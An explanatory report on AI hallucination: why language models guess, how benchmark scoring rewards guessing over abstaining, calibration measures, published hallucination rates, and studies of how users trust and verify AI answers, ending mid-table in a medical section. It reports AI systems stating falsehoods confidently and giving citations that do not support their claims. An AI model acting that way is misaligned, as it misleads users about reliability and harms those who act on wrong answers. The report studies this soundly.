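# AI systems that sound confident without grounds: user expectations, disclosure and regulation

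## What does it mean for an AI system to sound confident without grounds?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, as do many search assistants and customer-service tools. Their answers on familiar topics are mostly right, but the wrong ones are usually equally fluent and just as specific about names and dates. The wording therefore gives readers who do not already know the answer little help in judging whether it is right.

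In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Any one of these answers, seen alone, looks like a fact from a reference book, but together they show that the model had no grounds for any of them.

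### Basic terms

The *grounding* of an answer is the support it has in a source, in data or in knowledge the system reliably holds. A model that gives Einstein's birthday correctly however the question is worded has grounds for its answer, even if it cites no source. If one of the three dates for Kalai had happened to be right, it would have been a true answer without grounds.

*Hallucination* is the usual word for output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation", which its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, 2024) defines as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly defines hallucinations as cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Both definitions require the output to be false.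 Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative, which counts any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. The narrower definitions exclude a guess that happens to be correct, although a user who relies on it runs the same risk as with a wrong one.

Researchers also separate *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Miscounting the letters in a word in the prompt is intrinsic, while inventing birthdays for Kalai is extrinsic.

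People use "confidence" in several senses when they talk about AI systems. It may mean the tone of the wording, the percentage a system gives when a user asks for one, or the probability that the model's internal calculations assign to a piece of text. These can differ widely. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% sure are right. The same comparison can be made for the confidence users perceive, which may be higher than the model's own probabilities warrant. *Abstention* means saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Ungrounded confidence* means answering with more assurance than the system's chance of being right justifies.

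The term "hallucination" often covers three different failings. The first is simple error. A chatbot that writes "I am not sure, but possibly 1998" about an event of 1997 is wrong, but it has warned the user. The second is a wrong answer in an assured tone, which also misleads the user about how reliable the answer is. The third is a citation that does not support the claim. The claim may be true, but the link leads to a page that does not exist or to a real page that does not support it. An invented page is easier to catch, since anyone who follows the link finds out at once. If the page is real, the user has to open and read it to find the problem, and the presence of a link makes that seem unnecessary.

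These problems also have different remedies. Adding knowledge to a system reduces its errors, and making it better at declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong reduces its confident errors even if its knowledge stays the same. Neither helps much with a bad citation, which someone can find only by comparing the source with the claim.

### Why models guess

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal settings to predict that text well. In *post-training*, developers use human feedback and other techniques to refine the model into an assistant, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, trace models' guessing to both stages.

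The pretraining half of the argument holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur across millions of sentences, but a person's birthday follows no such pattern. If Adam Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model completing "Adam Kalai was born on" can predict little more than that a date comes next and what dates look like. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, its predictions are perfectly calibrated. It still has to output one day to finish the sentence, and that day will be wrong 364 times in 365. The user sees only the date, not the probabilities that would show how uncertain it is.

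To make this exact, the paper compares generating text with a yes-or-no task: given a statement, is it valid? The test for this task consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, if one counts as valid every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is a lower bound on errors:

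error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the fraction |V|/|E| is tiny, because every true date has 364 false ones beside it. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cutoff, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each falsehood carries a weight of only 1/(2|E|) there, but a falsehood that the classifier wrongly accepts has, by the definition of the cutoff, a probability above 1/|E| of turning up in the model's output. So where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a calibrated model will generate falsehoods.

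For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a calibrated pretrained model should hallucinate at a rate roughly no lower than the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur once, we should expect the model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. Country capitals occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

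Some errors have other causes. Models miscount letters because they process text in chunks of several letters, and they repeat falsehoods that were in their training text. Invented book and article references are harder for the theory to explain. Publications tend to be mentioned repeatedly online, so by the counting argument models should rarely get them wrong, but invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores such details less dependably than a database would. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture that does not follow from the theory.

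The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. The bound applies to calibrated pretrained models, and post-training can move a model away from calibration, though so far it has done so only partly.

Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare their models. These are standard sets of questions whose results appear on public leaderboards, and most mark each answer as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as an error. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that abstains whenever it is unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and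 developers tend to release whichever model scores higher.

The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on plain accuracy.

### A scoring rule under which abstaining can pay

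The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to announce the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

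and it beats abstaining whenever this is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The product pt occurs on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. Answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the middle value, which the *Nature* version corrects.) If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points from answering at a threshold of 0.5, so it should answer. At 0.75 it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With no penalty, the expected score equals the chance of being right, so guessing raises the expected score however small that chance is. Even a birthday picked at random, right once in 365 times, scores more on average than an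 honest "I don't know".

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done the same. The proposal differs in two ways. It would state the penalty to the model, so that the model can adjust to the stakes, and it would put penalties into the mainstream benchmarks instead of into separate hallucination tests that few people look at.

To see what difference the scoring makes, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models. It also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, because some of the discarded answers had been right.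 A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But when a point was deducted for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised scores. Gemini 3 Pro's average rose from 0.43 to 0.52, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

In the same experiment, the models abstained more when the question itself stated a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

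The incentive to guess follows arithmetically from how tests are scored, but this does not prove that tests cause the guessing. The experiment shows that scoring can determine whether a safeguard looks like an improvement. It does not show that a model trained under the new rules would learn to abstain at the right moments, and nothing compels developers to pursue leaderboard accuracy. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they need an answer to be. Someone settling a bet may word a question the same way as someone checking a drug dose.

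### Measuring calibration

Abstention is all or nothing. Calibration allows finer distinctions, and the standard measure of it is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts a system's answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. In symbols, for N answers in all,

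ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error is 0.14. Average confidence is 76% and accuracy is 70%, so overconfidence, the difference between the two, is only 6 points. Overconfidence in the high-confidence answers and underconfidence in the low-confidence ones partly cancel in that difference, but not in the calibration error. But a system that assigned 70% to every one of these answers would have a calibration error of zero, even though its percentages would be useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one.

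*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, prompting each to state how likely its answers were to be right. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended strongly on difficulty. Most of the models were underconfident on easy question sets, but they were far too confident on hard ones. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within one year, from sex and current age alone, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of their guesses were right. People show the same bias. It is an unfortunate bias in an adviser, because users most need to know how far to trust an answer when the question is hard.

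### How often current models guess

Those models are now old. The best regular figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test (Artificial Analysis, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and deducts points for wrong answers, which avoids the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. At launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on difficult questions.

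The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows a model the most computation. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

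It would be a mistake to read the first of these as "GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59% of the time". The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed when it could have abstained. Imagine a test of 100 questions on which each of four models gets 60 right and fails to answer 40 correctly. To the nearest whole question, the published rates would then mean:

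| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 | 24 of 84 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 | 4 of 64 (6%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 | 2 of 62 (3%) |

With a rate of 59%, the model is wrong on about 24% of all the questions. The 60 right answers are assumed for illustration, and real models differ in how many they get right. A model with the same 59% rate would give about 6 wrong answers if it failed to answer 10 questions correctly, and about 47 if it failed on 80.

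The last column probably matters most to users, because it shows the chance that an answer on the screen is false. That chance depends on how much a model knows and how readily it declines to answer when it doesn't know, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of AA-Omniscience questions it answers correctly, but it guesses on most of the rest. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would reach 0%.

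The rates also do not fall steadily from one release to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, the rate rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, as *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, also reported. Carbon still ranked first on the overall AA-Omniscience score, which counts right answers as well as wrong ones.

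Models of broadly similar ability from different companies, released within weeks of each other, range from 4% to 59%. The statistics of pretraining affect them all in the same way, so most of that difference must come from what developers do afterwards. Developers can therefore largely control how readily a model guesses.

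## What do users expect of AI answers, and how do they judge them?

Users mostly judge an AI answer by how it looks and by what they already believe about the product.

### Where the expectations come from

People partly judge chatbots as they judge one another. If a friend keeps correcting other people's grammar, we assume the friend can also write a good sentence. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes work by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about language models by the same kind of generalization. Generalizing this way works fairly well with humans because their abilities tend to go together. A lawyer who summarizes a statute clearly, for example, has probably read it. But a language model can summarize it just as clearly and then cite a case that does not exist. Fluency misleads for the same reason, since people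 who talk easily and precisely about a subject usually know it.

Search engines also shape what users expect of AI answers. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of many results pages, appear where users have for decades found the highest-ranked result, but that position is a poor guide to accuracy. In 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

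Providers add to the confusion by encouraging people to rely on AI answers while telling them to check those answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert. But in its terms of use, OpenAI tells customers not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, and it warns under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Google announced the US launch of AI Overviews in May 2024 under the heading "Let Google do the searching for you". The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that, in a legal dispute over the product, Google argues that people can simply verify the source.

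The advertising that promises expert answers and the caveats that tell users to check them can both be true, since experts make mistakes too. But they call for opposite behaviour, and anyone who checked every answer would lose much of the time the product is supposed to save. People also use the product because of the advertised promise, while most accept the terms of use without reading them. Whether a caveat can undo the impression that advertising creates is partly a legal question, and the US Federal Trade Commission has its own view of what consumers expect.

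### How well people can judge an answer from its text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from an answer's wording how likely it is to be right. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

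OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered short trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple choice, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They chose questions so that confidence levels from low to high were about equally represented.

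The first measure is the *calibration gap*, the difference between two expected calibration errors (ECE):

calibration gap = ECE of people's confidence − ECE of the model's confidence

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns a 90% probability of being right to 50 of them, and 45 of those are right. It assigns 50% to the other 50, and 25 of those are right. The model's calibration error is therefore zero. A reader finds all 100 answers equally convincing and gives each an 85% chance of being right. Since 70 are right, the reader's calibration error is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15, and the gap between the reader's error and the model's is also 0.15.

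This reader could close the gap by trusting every answer 15 points less, and would still have no idea which half to worry about. The *discrimination gap* captures that problem. It uses a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, received more confidence than a wrong one picked at random. With R right answers and W wrong ones,

AUC = 1/(R × W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

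where Cᵢ is the confidence in right answer i, Cⱼ is the confidence in wrong answer j, and I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's AUC. Take five answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 80% |
| B | Yes | 80% | 95% |
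| C | Yes | 60% | 70% |
| D | No | 70% | 90% |
| E | No | 40% | 75% |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's confidence ranks every pair correctly except C and D, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The reader ranks three pairs correctly (A over E, B over D and B over E), for an AUC of 0.50. The discrimination gap is 0.33.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Steyvers and colleagues found these values, from which the gaps follow by subtraction:

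| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | Calibration gap | AUC, model | AUC, people | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people were miscalibrated mainly because they were overconfident. On trivia, the calibration gap almost disappeared, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three. In every case, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's own probabilities contained much of the information they needed.

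The choice of questions probably exaggerates how overconfident people are in ordinary use. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions in the original sample correctly, but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment, which included a much larger share of doubtful ones. A participant who estimated the model's accuracy at 85% would therefore have looked badly overconfident in the experiment, despite being about right for the original sample. The discrimination result is less affected, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on the proportion of each.

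The second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version dropped the reasoning and kept only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with the bare sentence. The extra text did not help them judge the answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. People apparently treated length itself as a sign of quality.

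Wording mattered too. "I am not sure" lowered confidence more than "I am somewhat sure" did for all three models. When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell. This was a simulation after the fact, with cutoffs tuned on the same data, so it is better evidence that people can use such a cue than of how well a live system would supply one. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* that readers also differ in the probability they attach to the same hedging phrase.

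Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better-matched wording did not improve their choices. They could tell more often that an answer was unreliable, but they didn't know what the right one was. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it (AUC 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference too small to count as evidence).

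Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the explanations are so persuasive. The people who give feedback during post-training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward convincing text. Or the cause may be how models generate text, because the most likely continuation after an answer is an argument for that answer. The experiments do not show which conjecture is correct.

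### How many people trust the answers, and how many check

All three of those models are now obsolete, and many more people use their successors. In a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*).

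How many people say they trust AI answers depends heavily on what the survey asks. YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* found in February 2025 that 42% of British adults considered AI summaries on search pages trustworthy and 35% considered them untrustworthy. In October 2025, the BBC published audience research alongside *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study it led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the audience research, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. In June 2026, the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report found that 6% of people in the UK trust answers from AI chatbots, compared with a fifth across all the countries it covers, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

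British opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in 16 months. Summarising a text is a narrower task than answering questions about the news, and people may reasonably trust a system to do one but not the other. Only 4% of people in the UK used chatbots for news in 2026, so most respondents had little experience of what they were judging. People who see AI answers seem more trusting. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), 50% of people who saw AI-generated search answers trusted them. They said this was because the systems are fast and draw together a lot of information, but neither makes a given answer correct.

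In the same six countries, a third of people said that they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said that they rarely or never did. Two figures cited from the Digital News Report 2026 differ because they are shares of different groups. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to original news sources. The Decoder gives 4%, which is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not get news from chatbots. About 10% of people get news from them weekly, and 42% of that group would be roughly 4% of everyone.

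Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% do so to verify facts, and others may simply want to read more. If the 44% and the earlier click-through figure describe the same people, fewer than one chatbot user in five often follows a link to verify something. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, puts the share of ChatGPT users who click links at only one in four. All these figures are self-reported and probably overstate how often people click and check. Still, many respondents to the 2025 survey said they verify answers about health and politics, which suggests that people check more when the stakes are higher.

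Users who don't click on a citation may still trust an answer because they recognize the publisher's name. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, uses a survey to argue that publishers' names play a crucial part in making AI answers plausible. The article appeared in a trade paper for publishers, who benefit from that conclusion, but the mechanism is believable. A reader who trusts the BBC has reason to trust a sentence that cites it, if the BBC article supports the sentence.

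### How reliable the answers and citations were

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 responses generated in late May and early June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses and at least a minor issue in 81%.

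The 45% figure counts responses with a significant issue of any kind, so the common news summary "AI is wrong 45% of the time" overstates the result. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses. These were claims that the cited page did not support, missing sources, or attributions that nobody could verify. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. The test was also stricter about attribution than most users would be, because the raters worked for the news organizations whose material the assistants were using, and the prompts asked for those organizations' sources where possible.

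The assistants in the study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but when asked why astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", references that make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. Perplexity gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK a list of 19 links about an earthquake in Myanmar but used only three of them in its answer. A long list of sources can therefore affect readers much as a long explanation does.

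On the BBC's questions, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the models have since changed several times. More recently, for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive topics. But chatbots still presented outdated figures as current, or gave a rule that holds in one part of the United Kingdom as if it held everywhere. These faults are harder for a reader to spot than a bizarre claim, because nothing in the text shows that a caveat is missing.

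### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own attention and judgement. Psychologists studying pilots and cockpit automation in the 1990s distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the system even though other instruments contradict it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. With chatbots, repeating a false date from an answer would be an error of commission. Failing to ask whether a rule also applies in Scotland, because the answer didn't mention Scotland, would be an error of omission.

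Deferring to a machine is not always a bias. The participants who overruled GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 did worse than the models, so they would have done better by following the models, even though that meant accepting many wrong answers. Deference becomes a mistake when the person knows better or could easily find out. Studying that mistake requires participants who know the subject.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced quiz players for two tournaments, in which nine teams worked with 16 AI agents. On "tossup" questions, where the first player to buzz answers, a team could leave its AI free to buzz or mute it for the rest of the game, without knowing what it would say. On "bonus" questions, the humans committed to their own answer, saw the answers of two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer.

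Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether teams muted an AI. In one game, an AI heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but in 73% of cases teams muted later than would have been best, after the AI had already lost them points. In another 18%, they muted too early and went without its help for almost ten of the game's twenty questions on average.

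On the bonus questions, the humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final answers 81.7%. That was better than picking the more accurate of the two AI answers every time (77.6%), which no real team could do. Teams gave up a correct answer because of an AI (*overreliance*) in only 1.7% of opportunities. They kept a wrong answer when an AI offered the right one (*underreliance*) in 3.9%, but this rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents agreed with the humans' mistake.

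Knowing the subject did not make a team good at using AI. One of the strongest teams relied too little on its AI agents and one of the weakest relied too much, while teams in the middle came closest to the right amount. When players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they accepted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Experts thus behaved much like the lay participants in the earlier study when a question fell outside their knowledge.

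They also relied on some of the same surface cues. Gor and colleagues compared the features of an explanation that predicted whether the AI was right with those that predicted whether players chose it. Coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question predicted correct answers, while quotations and wording that resembled the question predicted players' choices. The only feature that ranked high on both lists was whether the explanation tied its answer to specific clues. The agents' confidence scores were of little use, as teams were right 52.3% of the time when they based their decisions on them.

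Players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the later rounds. Their error rate on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18%. The tournaments were small, the questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of AI, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates will not carry over to other settings. The learning also depended on immediate feedback, which most chatbot users lack. Quiz players find out within moments whether the AI was right, and lose points if it was not. Someone who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot and never looks it up does not discover the mistake.

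## How do users' expectations turn wrong answers into harm?

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. A chatbot gives false information, a user believes it and does something as a result, and that action costs someone money, health or time. The chain can break at any point, since the user may doubt the answer, never need it, or act on it and get lucky. For a single answer,

expected harm = P(error) × P(reliance | error) × loss

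where P(error) is the chance that the answer is wrong, P(reliance | error) is the chance that the user acts on it if it is wrong, and the loss is the average cost when that happens. Better models reduce the first factor. Users' expectations affect the second, which can rise while the first falls.

Suppose people put 1,000 questions to an older system and 1,000 to a newer one:

| | Older system | Newer system |
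|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Share of wrong answers that users rely on | 30% | 70% |
| Harmful errors | 30 | 35 |

The newer system makes half as many errors but does more harm, because its users have mostly stopped checking. The two systems would do equal harm if reliance on the newer one were 60%, twice the old rate. These figures are illustrative, and reliance may well rise more slowly as systems improve. The newer system also gives 50 more right answers, which are not counted in the formula, and their benefit could easily outweigh the harm from the five extra harmful errors.

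To find out whether this happens with real products, researchers would need the error rate on the questions people actually ask, which may differ a lot from the benchmark rate. They would also need to know what users did after each wrong answer. Providers have the conversations but rarely see what happens next, and people who acted on a wrong answer often don't know that it was wrong. Losses would take longest to measure, since the cost of a bad pension decision may not show for decades.

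Averages for the three factors would still not be enough, because the harm also depends on which errors people rely on. Suppose 90 of the older system's 100 errors would cost $1 each and the other 10 would cost $1,000 each. If users rely on 30% of each kind, they lose 27 × $1 + 3 × $1,000 = $3,027. If they are more careful with the serious questions, and rely on 29 of the $1 errors and one of the $1,000 errors, they lose $1,029, even though they still rely on 30% of the errors overall. People who verify answers about their health but little else may therefore avoid much of the harm.

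### Medicine

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether laypeople believe inaccurate medical answers. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as highly accurate if nobody said no and at most two said maybe. By this standard, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

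Online participants then read ten questions with one answer each, drawn from 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they did about as well as a coin toss. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them:

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
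|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The accurate AI answers beat the doctors' answers in the first three rows by statistically significant margins. The inaccurate ones did about as well as the doctors' in every row. In the third experiment, 100 people saw answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers. The labels made no significant difference to trust in the inaccurate ones, so knowing that an AI had written a bad answer apparently did not make people warier of it.

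Shekar and colleagues conclude that participants were inclined to follow "potentially harmful medical advice". This goes further than their data support, because an answer could fall into the low-accuracy group if three of four physicians said "maybe", and the participants were only imagining themselves as patients. The doctors' replies on HealthTap were also a weak comparison, because they were often hurried and full of typing errors. Still, participants found 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, so they were clearly not detecting the problems that the physicians saw.

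*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial of what 1,298 UK adults would decide to do about medical symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone has symptoms at home, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use their usual methods, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

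| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

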